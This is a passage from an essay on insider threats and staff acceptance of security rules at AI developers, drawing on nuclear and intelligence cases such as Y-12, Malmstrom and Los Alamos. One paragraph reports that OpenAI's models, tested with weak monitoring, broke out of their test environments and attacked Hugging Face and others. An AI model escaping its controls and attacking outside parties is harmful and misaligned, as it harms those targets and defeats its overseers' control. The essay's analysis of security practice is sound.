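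The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces one charge under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI also said that it used its own models to work out where the device came from.

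Prosecutors and the defence disagree about how serious the case is. Judge Alex Tse first jailed Alfozan as a flight risk, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay bail of any amount. On 24 November the judge released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

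The next day, prosecutors made larger claims in a motion to send him back to jail. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), they said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, including at least one involving representatives of a foreign government and many with discussions that might contain trade secrets. They also said they had found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December.

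These claims are still allegations, but if they are true, OpenAI discovered the recording later than it first appeared. OpenAI copied the memory card of the device that staff found, but the copy yielded no readable files, according to the FBI's affidavit. The recordings therefore probably came from somewhere else. Dozens of meetings would also hardly fit into the two days that the device was apparently in place. Earlier recording would have gone undetected despite the cameras, the logs and the people using the rooms.

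Alfozan's motive is unknown, and the original complaint does not allege one. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. In May 2026 this person told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and prosecutors say he replied "100", apparently to agree. They also say the Saudi government booked one-way flights home for him and his family for 12 October. This evidence is consistent with him working for a state, but also with him hoping to impress a future employer. Neither motive would depend much on whether he considered OpenAI's rules legitimate.

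OpenAI's technical controls seem to have been better at identifying a suspect than at preventing the recording. A curious engineer got useful information about executives' meetings from the internal AI tool, and Gioino reports that OpenAI had not said whether anyone noticed his questions before staff found the device. OpenAI could easily have restricted what he could learn from the tool, and this would not have depended on his attitude. Finding the device depended on people, but OpenAI has not said whether they were security staff on a routine search or employees who happened to look behind the television.

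### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

None of these three men is known to have objected to his employer's rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner did object to OpenAI's security, which he thought was too weak. He worked on a team that researched how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing model weights or important algorithmic insights, and that he shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning over the memo, and that the personnel department told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

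OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking, according to press reports at the time. He said the supposed leak was a document on preparations for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. He also said OpenAI told him that his memo about security was the reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

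The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, but what his colleagues believed may matter more for the legitimacy of OpenAI's rules. Colleagues who believed him would have concluded that taking a security concern to the board could get them fired. If they believed the company instead, they could conclude that it enforced confidentiality even against a well-regarded researcher, though they would probably ask whether it treated other people who had shared drafts the same way.

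The case also shows that someone can care a great deal about security and still come into conflict with a security rule. By his own account, Aschenbrenner decided for himself which parts of the document were sensitive before sending it out. That might have been reasonable if everyone did it, but OpenAI believed he should have deferred to the company's judgement.

### Years of warnings about lax security

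Others at OpenAI had concerns similar to Aschenbrenner's. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on five people familiar with the matter, says that staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

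Their most specific complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large collection, and anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. The collection's size may once have deterred a thief, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

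OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said the code collection did not contain its model weights, and that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

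In August 2026 the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the change. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, doubted that AI companies would give up speed for long. He wrote that because competition was so intense, their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

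A separate *New York Times* investigation found a similar pattern in how OpenAI tested its models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary of the same investigation in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

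OpenAI may not be the only developer with this problem. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, interviewed people from several leading developers. It heard of employees taking work laptops to a nearby Starbucks, according to The Washington Times (2024). It also heard, second-hand, of a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model yet resembled the company's own. That reasoning is poor, because a competent thief has good reason to hide what he has stolen. Gladstone did not name the companies, and Google DeepMind responded that it took security seriously.

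All these accounts are biased, because employees who are content with their company's security have little reason to call a journalist. Most of the employees who did speak to journalists also did so anonymously. But the *New York Times* saw messages from the two employees, and OpenAI's decision to move so many engineers suggests that at least some of the complaints had substance.

### How leaders can undermine their own rules

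Most research on resistance to security rules concerns employees who find them too strict, intrusive or time-consuming. The OpenAI accounts suggest that rules can also lose legitimacy when leaders do not appear to take security seriously. An employee may accept an inconvenient rule because the company says the threat is serious. If the same company lets everyone read code from projects they do not work on, or refuses to delay a launch for better monitoring, the employee may conclude that its leaders do not believe the threat is serious.

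Beetham's conditions for legitimacy help explain this. A rule needs a justification that both executives and staff believe, and staff who doubt that their executives believe it have less reason to accept it themselves. Staff also have less reason to accept the justification for a rule that is ineffective. A researcher who must not discuss a project at lunch may see little point in keeping quiet if several hundred colleagues can look it up.

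A 2017 meta-analysis of research on security policies by Cram and colleagues gives this argument some indirect support, since it found that commitment from top management had one of the larger links to compliance. But none of the reports about OpenAI measured whether staff followed the rules less carefully after leaders ignored the warnings. The employees who complained may well have been among the most careful. Any damage was more likely among colleagues who saw that nothing happened and decided that security was optional or that reporting problems was a waste of effort.

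A developer might win over staff who think its security rules are too strict by speeding up approvals or explaining the rules better. To satisfy staff who think the rules are too lax, it would have to spend money, restrict executives' own access or postpone a launch. Both groups would get the same low score on a survey that measured only whether staff respected the rules. A company that relaxed its rules in response could lose the people who cared most about security.

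### Tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since become much stricter. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to divide sensitive work into "tents", projects that only approved employees could discuss. Employees developing its o1 model had to check that anyone listening was also on the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint checks on some doors and cut more computers off from outside networks.

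Constantin summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report on further measures. OpenAI has physical areas for such projects, turnstiles, and separate zones for public and private meeting rooms. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

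Most of these measures still depend partly on how employees behave.

| Measure | Company | What it still needs from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted projects and project areas | OpenAI | Members do not discuss the work outside |
| Turnstiles and separate meeting zones | OpenAI | Nobody lends a badge or lets a stranger follow them in |
| Building closed to most employees | Meta | Staff challenge visitors who should not be there |
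| Vetting | Anthropic | Applicants and referees give honest answers |
| Internal-risk staff | Anthropic | Colleagues tell them about worrying behaviour |

A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him, which shows how easily one favour can defeat an entrance control. Restricted projects are less vulnerable because they limit what any one person can give away.

Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and people backed by foreign states could pressure its employees. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence that anyone has tried to pressure employees. The statement about false identities is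 stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened.

Perceived legitimacy is unlikely to stop a false applicant. But an employee under pressure may want help, and whether they ask for it depends on how they expect internal-risk staff to respond. If they expect to lose their job or immigration status, they may keep quiet, as some of Teixeira's colleagues did when they feared security officials would overreact. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, but a young researcher might find it harder to confide in them than in a manager.

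### What staff think of the new measures

No published survey or experiment shows how employees at any of these companies judge the restricted areas, the vetting or the internal-risk teams. Journalists have relied mostly on executives, company statements and people familiar with the plans for their descriptions of the measures. The measures may have earned respect from staff who had asked for them, or annoyed the whole staff.

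The little direct evidence is anecdotal. One person told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI's restrictions were at first very tight, with people having access to everything or nothing, but that the company later became better at giving staff access to only what they needed. This suggests some of the early frustration came from poorly drawn boundaries, which a company can correct. Meta's dispute over tracking software is a poor guide to how staff view security rules, because the software had no security purpose.

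Nationality may be the most sensitive issue. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and officials described both cases as matters of national security. A developer might respond by watching its foreign staff more closely. It would have some reason to ask about foreign ties, since Herbig's figures show that loyalty to another country or cause was a more common motive in cases that began after 1989. But American AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and almost all of them are innocent. Treating them as suspects would breach the even-handedness that procedural justice requires, and might make the people foreign governments are most likely to approach less willing to report being approached.

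Shunyu Yao, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was his strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. He is only one person, and he objected to the company's public position, not its office rules. Still, a company whose Chinese staff already feel unwelcome will find it harder to convince them that its vetting is fair.

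Giving everyone the same background questionnaire, as in the draft SL5 standard, would avoid part of this problem. A developer could also ask about pressures that may affect anyone, such as debts, threats to relatives or an unexpected offer of paid consulting. Either approach might have missed Ding, but both would treat him like an American colleague with the same access.

Developers could find out more without publishing anything sensitive. OpenAI, for instance, could have surveyed staff before and after restricting a project, asking whether they thought the boundary was sensible and applied to executives too, and whether they would report a friend who ignored it. It could then have compared the answers with the number of access requests, complaints and reports from the same teams to see whether people who approved of the restrictions behaved differently.

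## Security culture in nuclear and intelligence organisations

Nuclear and intelligence organisations have spent decades trying to get employees to take security rules seriously. Some nuclear sites already ask their staff what they think of security, and AI developers could do the same. The experience of these organisations can help test the fourth premise, that an organisation can act to make its rules seem more legitimate.

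### The IAEA model

Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation's members treat security in daily work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, described a model of it in *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008). The model has a foundation of beliefs, a middle layer of principles, and a top layer of systems and behaviour with 30 characteristics.

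| Part of the model | Contents |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists; nuclear security is important |
| Principles | Motivation, leadership, responsibility, competence, learning |
| Management systems | 17 characteristics, including clear roles, training and checks on trustworthiness |
| Leadership behaviour | 8 characteristics, including use of authority, communication and involvement of staff |
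| Personnel behaviour | Professional conduct, accountability, following procedures, teamwork, vigilance |

The IAEA puts beliefs at the bottom of its model of security culture because it thinks they cause the behaviour at the top. A technician who thinks nobody would steal from the site will probably see its locks as a nuisance. Assessors can't observe beliefs directly, so they try to infer them from systems and behaviour.

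The two basic beliefs in the IAEA's model are closer to agreement with the purpose of security rules than to perceived legitimacy, because neither concerns anyone's right to make the rules. A physicist may be convinced that thieves want the site's uranium and still think the security manager has no right to search her bag. But the IAEA also recommends procedural justice, though not by that name, when it advises managers to explain the principles to staff, show that the organisation applies them consistently and involve staff in decisions where appropriate.

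IAEA guidance from 2017 lists five attitudes that assessors are likely to meet: ownership, participation, compliance, apathy and avoidance. Compliance means following the rules whether or not doing so improves security, which resembles obeying a legitimate authority whatever it orders. Ownership means treating security as one's own responsibility. A site probably needs both, because people who feel responsible for security may also feel free to decide which rules improve it, as Aschenbrenner apparently did at OpenAI.

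### A self-assessment in Indonesia

A site that follows the IAEA's method assesses its own security culture. Senior managers announce the exercise and appoint a team from several departments. The team surveys staff, interviews some of them about puzzling answers, reviews documents and watches people at work. It then rates each characteristic green (good), yellow (some gaps) or red (serious problems), and draws up a plan with management. The IAEA says that taking part must be voluntary and answers confidential, or staff will not be frank.

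Indonesia's nuclear agency used all four methods in 2015 at three research facilities in Serpong. Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues (2018) report in *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* that 277 people, about 52% of the workforce, answered a survey of 30 statements. The team also invited 45 employees to interviews and observed a training exercise.

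The average score was 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The team assessed twelve characteristics, whose averages ranged from 4.60 to 5.67, and only motivation fell below 5, the threshold for green. Most interviewees thought the facilities had no clear system for rewarding good security. About 18% of survey respondents disagreed that their superior made time to guide them on security. Researchers and administrative staff, who made up 198 of the 277 respondents, gave lower scores than managers and guards, and some of them thought security was the guards' job.

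Averages like these can hide a serious problem. If 80% of staff answer 6 ("agree") to a statement that their colleagues follow procedures and 20% answer 2 ("disagree"), the average is 5.2 and the rating is green, although one person in five has seen something worrying. The Indonesian team looked for split answers like this and asked about them in interviews, which was more useful than the colour ratings.

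Antariksawan and colleagues did not compare the scores with breaches, near misses or the results of security tests. They also do not say whether scores had risen since a trial assessment that began in 2012, although staff wrote 122 comments the second time, up from 35. They describe another assessment, at Bulgaria's Kozloduy power plant, that surveyed 600 employees and concluded that the method itself improves security, but they cite no measurement of that improvement.

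No published study appears to link a nuclear site's culture scores to its later security record. Such a study would be hard to do because serious incidents are rare and sites keep minor ones secret. Ratings of whole countries don't fill the gap. In an index published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, Belgium gained 50 points for security culture. NTI attributes the gain to Belgium mentioning security culture in an annual report or regulations and requiring sites to assess it. The score therefore measures whether a government asks for a good culture rather than how staff behave, such as whether guards check alarms.

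### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through three fences, poured blood on the building that holds the highly enriched uranium and beat on its wall with a hammer.

The protesters set off several alarms, but guards had grown used to alarms. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Animals caused many of the false alarms, according to Oak Ridge Today. If the number of real intrusions stays the same, a tenfold rise in false alarms makes each alarm about a tenth as likely to be real.

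The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded to the protesters. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the protesters hammering mistook it for maintenance, because workmen often arrived at night without notice. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

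A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders broke in had been out of order for about six months. Y-12's managers, unlike those at a similar site in Texas, did not class cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. The managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the failures. When a device failed, they relied on sending an officer to look, and a senior official later said that this, together with the false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The company that employed the guards had raised many concerns about the new security system, but the project's manager deferred many of them as later improvements. Official reviews had rated the site's security highly.

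Y-12 had strict rules, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that the guards doubted their managers' right to make them. But the guards had learned that alarms were usually false, and they could reasonably infer from a camera left broken for half a year that their managers were not very worried. Explaining better why alarms matter would have done little while animals caused most of them. Acting on the guards' concerns would have done more, and would also have shown them respect. After the break-in, the site reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, so it could have done this earlier.

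The managers' response to the break-in may not have helped the legitimacy of the security rules. The site dismissed the first officer on the scene, and the watchdog group POGO called him a scapegoat in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*. He had performed poorly, but so had the people who left the cameras broken. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard supervisor's patrol car. Officers had widely shared the questions and answers beforehand, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). They denied meaning to cheat, but the Inspector General doubted them. Intense scrutiny after the break-in had apparently not made them more careful to keep the test honest.

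### The missile officers at Malmstrom

Young officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who operate nuclear missiles from underground launch centres, took a written test every month. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that many of them had been sharing answers by text message, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Investigators came across the cheating while searching officers' phones in a drug inquiry.

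U.S. Air Force missile officers who cheated on a proficiency exam did so because they felt they had to score 100%, according to the Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide whom to promote. General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, said that none of the officers had needed to cheat to reach the 90% pass mark. When the whole force retook the exam, 95.6% of 472 officers passed, which was about the usual rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*.

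The demand for perfect scores was unreasonable. Suppose a test has 30 questions and an officer has a 98% chance of answering each one correctly. She will reach the 90% pass mark more than 99 times in 100, but she will get a perfect score only 55% of the time. Her chance of twelve perfect scores in a year is less than one in 1,000. An officer who knew the work very well would therefore fall short several times a year unless she cheated.

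The official investigation found 79 officers at fault. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives a breakdown.

| What the officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received information about the test | 30 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

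The superiors of the officers who cheated on tests at Malmstrom probably knew that something was wrong. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of respondents to the investigation's survey agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour. The investigators did not find that any commander took part in or knew of the specific cheating at Malmstrom, but they concluded that leaders had demanded high scores while quietly tolerating help for officers who might fall short. Instructors at the training base had led students to expect help with tests at their units.

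Of these cases, Malmstrom most clearly shows the effects of strictness. The officers faced a written rule against cheating, a written pass mark of 90% and an unwritten pass mark of 100%, and could not easily satisfy all three. Nobody seems to have given them a good reason for the 100% mark. The Air Force also found that constant inspection and micromanagement had alienated junior officers, and that fear of failure kept them from admitting weaknesses. Outside inspections did not reveal these problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that inspectors who visited the base in October 2013, during the period of the cheating, found "zero errors".

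The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the wing resigned. It also put less emphasis on perfect scores and asked its people what else should change. A working group of 69, drawn from the missile bases and outside the missile force, collected nearly 2,000 surveys, interviewed 835 people and produced almost 400 proposals. This was procedural justice on a large scale, and the Air Force also paid for repairs and better living conditions. The reforms would be good evidence for the fourth premise if the Air Force had measured officers' honesty and their views of the rules before and after, but the figures it gave at the time cover only how many people it consulted.

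### The shutdown at Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that two computer disks of classified data were missing. A week later, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, a retired admiral, Peter Nanos, called the scientists "cowboys and buttheads" and halted nearly all work at the laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and also does a great deal of open science. The US energy secretary said the investigation had so far found "widespread disregard of security procedures" among employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004).

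Thousands of people at Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped their normal work and joined a search for disks that had never existed. Someone had recorded bar codes for disks that nobody made, as Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed* reports. Staff might have discovered the mistake within weeks if two employees had not signed an inventory sheet without taking the inventory, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. Some activities did not resume for more than six months. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and the government agency that oversaw it estimated up to $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not tracked the time its staff spent on the shutdown.

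Many scientists thought Nanos had overreacted and insulted them. The physicist Brad Lee Holian, who had worked at the laboratory for 32 years, told Physics Today (*LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*) that it did not have "a bunch of arrogant butthead cowboys". He also published a reply to the director's charges. Other employees set up a blog, where many celebrated when Nanos announced his resignation in May 2005. One wrote to Physics Today (*Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*) that the shutdown had devastated morale and that the accident rate had gone up. The people who wrote letters and blog posts were probably angrier than average, and a rise in recorded accidents may only mean that frightened staff reported more of them.

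Nanos was right about some things. A weapons laboratory has a real security problem if it cannot tell whether two classified disks exist, or if people sign for checks they have not made. GAO reported that teams found more than 3,400 safety and security issues during the shutdown. Holian's article, *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004), quotes Nanos as telling staff that powerful people in Congress believed academic culture was incompatible with a high-security laboratory. He may have thought that only drastic action would save the laboratory.

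But he failed nearly all of Tyler's criteria for judging procedures. He announced that staff were at fault before anyone had established the facts, punished thousands for the suspected conduct of a few, and insulted them in public. He did give a reason for the shutdown, but it turned out to be false, which is worse than giving none because staff will remember it when they hear the next reason. A narrower halt, covering the group that owned the disks and the inventory system, would have been easier to defend and might have found the error sooner.

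Y-12, Malmstrom and Los Alamos are good evidence that leaders can quickly damage staff's respect for their rules, through habits that the organisations could have stopped. The evidence that leaders can build that respect is weaker. Greenberg's pay-cut experiment and the policing trials suggest that considerate treatment changes behaviour, but the nuclear industry has not published anything comparable.

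### Overclassification

People can also lose respect for security rules when too much is kept secret, a problem intelligence agencies have long debated. In 1971 the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart, who sided with the newspapers, wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He expected cynical or careless people to disregard such a system, and others to use it to protect or promote themselves. In 1997 a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan similarly argued that people would respect the government's secrets more if it had fewer of them.

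Officials say they classify too much. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Evidence that this makes people careless is much harder to find. To test this, researchers would need to ask cleared staff how much of the material they handle deserves protection, then compare the answers with how they handle it. No such survey seems to be public.

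The indirect evidence is mixed. Bunn and Sagan write that employees typically ignore rules they find senseless, and may then come to follow security rules only when convenient. They quote one specialist's opinion that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. However, the "shadow security" interviews suggest that people can lose patience with particular rules and still care about what the rules protect.

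Secrecy may be a special case, because a reader often cannot tell whether a document is dangerous. A dull-looking delivery schedule might help a spy who already has the other information needed to make use of it. Staff who judged each document for themselves would sometimes be wrong, so the agency needs them to trust the classification label. They have good reason to trust it if most labels on subjects they know are justified, but little reason if the agency classifies press cuttings and canteen menus. This makes Stewart's argument plausible, even without survey evidence.

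### Why cleared staff seldom report colleagues

People who hold security clearances usually have a duty to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, but they rarely do. In 2003 Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies studied the problem for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. They found that supervisors and colleagues were willing to report acts with an obvious link to security, such as giving classified documents to someone without a clearance, but not personal problems such as heavy drinking, because they could not see what these had to do with national security.

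This looks like a judgement about the limits of an employer's authority. Staff accept that the agency may ask about its documents but not about a friend's marriage. But drinking, debt and quarrels are among the early signs on Shaw and Sellers's critical path, and by the time someone hands over documents it is too late to prevent the harm. An agency could explain better how these problems relate to insider risk. It could also offer the colleague help instead of an investigation, which would make reporting feel less like a betrayal.

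Even open threats may go unreported. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. There he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Bunn and Sagan note that the rules required colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did.

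Colleagues sometimes stay silent because reporting is too much trouble. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have taken a long and cumbersome procedure. The army was short of officers with his skills, some colleagues feared accusations of discrimination against a Muslim, and he was about to move to another base. His written evaluations were all positive. His superiors could have accepted the reporting rules as legitimate and still had reasons to leave the job to someone else. A quicker procedure would have removed at least one of those reasons.

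### When trust hides an insider

Good morale can make managers less alert to insider threats, which is the first lesson on Bunn and Sagan's list. Organisations that see their staff as an elite, including intelligence agencies and many nuclear sites, stress loyalty because it helps people work well together, but their managers may come to believe that betrayal happens only elsewhere. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, assume that some employees will steal. Bunn and Sagan also warn of the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that a likeable colleague is trustworthy.

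Their main example is the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence, but she refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community. In October two of them, one a long-serving favourite, killed her. Her objection to singling out Sikhs was fair, but a better answer would have been to reduce the harm any guard could do, whatever his religion, instead of relying on her trust in the ones she knew.

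Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one collection of cases from guarded, non-nuclear sites. About a tenth of the crimes in the same collection involved several insiders acting together, which can defeat a control that requires two people's approval. Such a control can also fail when both people are loyal. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where the vault opened only if two managers cooperated. The robbers reportedly held the managers' families hostage, so both managers could have opened the vault even if they thought the bank's rules were entirely legitimate.

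Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are more likely to do harm and less likely to report odd behaviour. Complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work and dealing with bullying managers are, they say, cheap remedies. They admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of something as serious as nuclear theft. Employers can probably stay vigilant without alienating staff by checking everyone routinely, so that a check implies no suspicion. At many nuclear sites, everybody walks through a radiation detector on the way out.

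General Eugene Habiger, once head of security at the Energy Department, said that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". This is close to the strong form of the claim about legitimacy, but he did not base the percentages on measurements. The break-in at Y-12 shows how hard it would be to measure the two shares separately. The Inspector General thought that if one feature of a faulty device had been working, it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. The device was broken because of how managers set priorities, so the failure involved both equipment and culture.

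### What AI developers can borrow

Some of these lessons apply to AI developers with little change. A developer's software for spotting unusual file access can produce as many false alarms as the fences at Y-12, and analysts will then stop reading the alerts. Expecting every employee to pass every simulated phishing test will lead some to warn their friends about the tests. When a laptop seems to be missing, the security team should check that it existed before accusing anyone. A short, concrete list of behaviour to report would probably work better than a general appeal for vigilance.

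Other parts of the nuclear and intelligence system are harder to copy. Private vetting is less thorough than a government clearance, but the loss may be smaller than it appears, since Mobley had unescorted access to parts of nuclear plants and Ames passed his lie-detector tests. People who apply for a clearance also know before they join that the government will ask about their debts and foreign friends. Many AI researchers joined companies with few such rules, and may feel that their employer has changed the terms if it starts asking later. New staff might accept the questions more easily if the company tells them before they sign.

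Criminal law also helps governments more than it helps AI developers. In the United States, passing classified defence information to someone not entitled to it can be a crime even if no money changes hands. Prosecutors can charge an AI engineer who steals trade secrets, as they did Ding, but an indiscreet remark about a training method at dinner will usually be no more than a breach of contract. Developers therefore have less deterrence against the leaks that are hardest to detect. Deterrence has limits in government too, since the Malmstrom officers risked their careers to gain a few marks on a test they would have passed anyway.

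Fast hiring is a more serious difficulty, since the IAEA warns that culture changes slowly. If a company doubles in size within a year and nobody leaves, half its staff at the end of that year will have joined during it. New staff pick up local habits quickly, whether good or bad. Three-quarters of the officers accused at Malmstrom were lieutenants, and a retired Air Force officer suggested that they had probably adopted the standards they found on arrival. The habits of a new researcher's own team in the first few weeks, such as whether it shares logins, may matter more than the company's security training.

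Many AI researchers come from universities, where publishing is how people earn credit and find their next job. Los Alamos is the nearest comparison, because its scientists also publish and think of themselves as part of a wider field. But Los Alamos had the advantage of a fairly stable legal distinction between what is secret and what is not, which AI developers lack. A training method that a researcher may not mention this year could appear in a competitor's paper next year, and the researchers are often the first to know when that happens. Asking them to help decide what to keep secret, and removing restrictions once a secret is out, would give them a say and keep the list of secrets short.

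## Secrecy about dangerous capabilities and disclosure on grounds of conscience

Even researchers who help decide what their company keeps secret will not always accept the decision. They have most reason to object when a secret affects the safety of people outside the company, such as when an unreleased model can do something dangerous. The developer may then want to hide both how to produce the dangerous capability and the fact that a model has it. Different insiders are likely to disclose these two secrets, though people often treat them as one.

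### The method and the fact

Suppose a model finds a way to break a widely used encryption system. Anyone who has the method, meaning the attack itself and the training that enabled the model to find it, can use it or sell it. Someone who knows only the fact that such an attack exists can look for the method, but can also replace the encryption or ask the government to act.

Learning that a model has found an attack may be enough to make an attacker start searching for it. Suppose a criminal group would gain $10 million from a working attack, and a search for one would cost $1 million. If the group thinks it has a 5% chance of success, its expected gain is $500,000, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't search. If an employee then reveals that a model has found such an attack, the group may raise its estimate to 60%, and its expected gain to $6 million. A bank that could lose $10 million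 to the attack, and could replace its encryption for $1 million, might do a similar calculation and also act only after the disclosure.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a disclosure depends on how quickly each can act. A large bank may need years to replace its encryption, which favours the attacker. But a leading state agency would probably already be searching for such weaknesses, so it would learn little. The amount of detail matters too, and an employee talking to a journalist might not limit the detail as carefully as the joint statements on cryptography did in December 2026. Some statements also reveal part of the method, such as a report that a model's safeguards fail when users write in a particular language.

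### Why conscientious staff might disclose a danger

An employee who steals for money usually wants the method for producing a dangerous capability, while a recruited agent wants to secretly pass on both the method and the fact that the capability exists. Conscientious employees may be the most likely to deliberately disclose that it exists, if they believe that public safety matters more than the company's rules, that outsiders need to know about the danger, that the secrecy mainly serves the company, and that complaining internally would achieve nothing.

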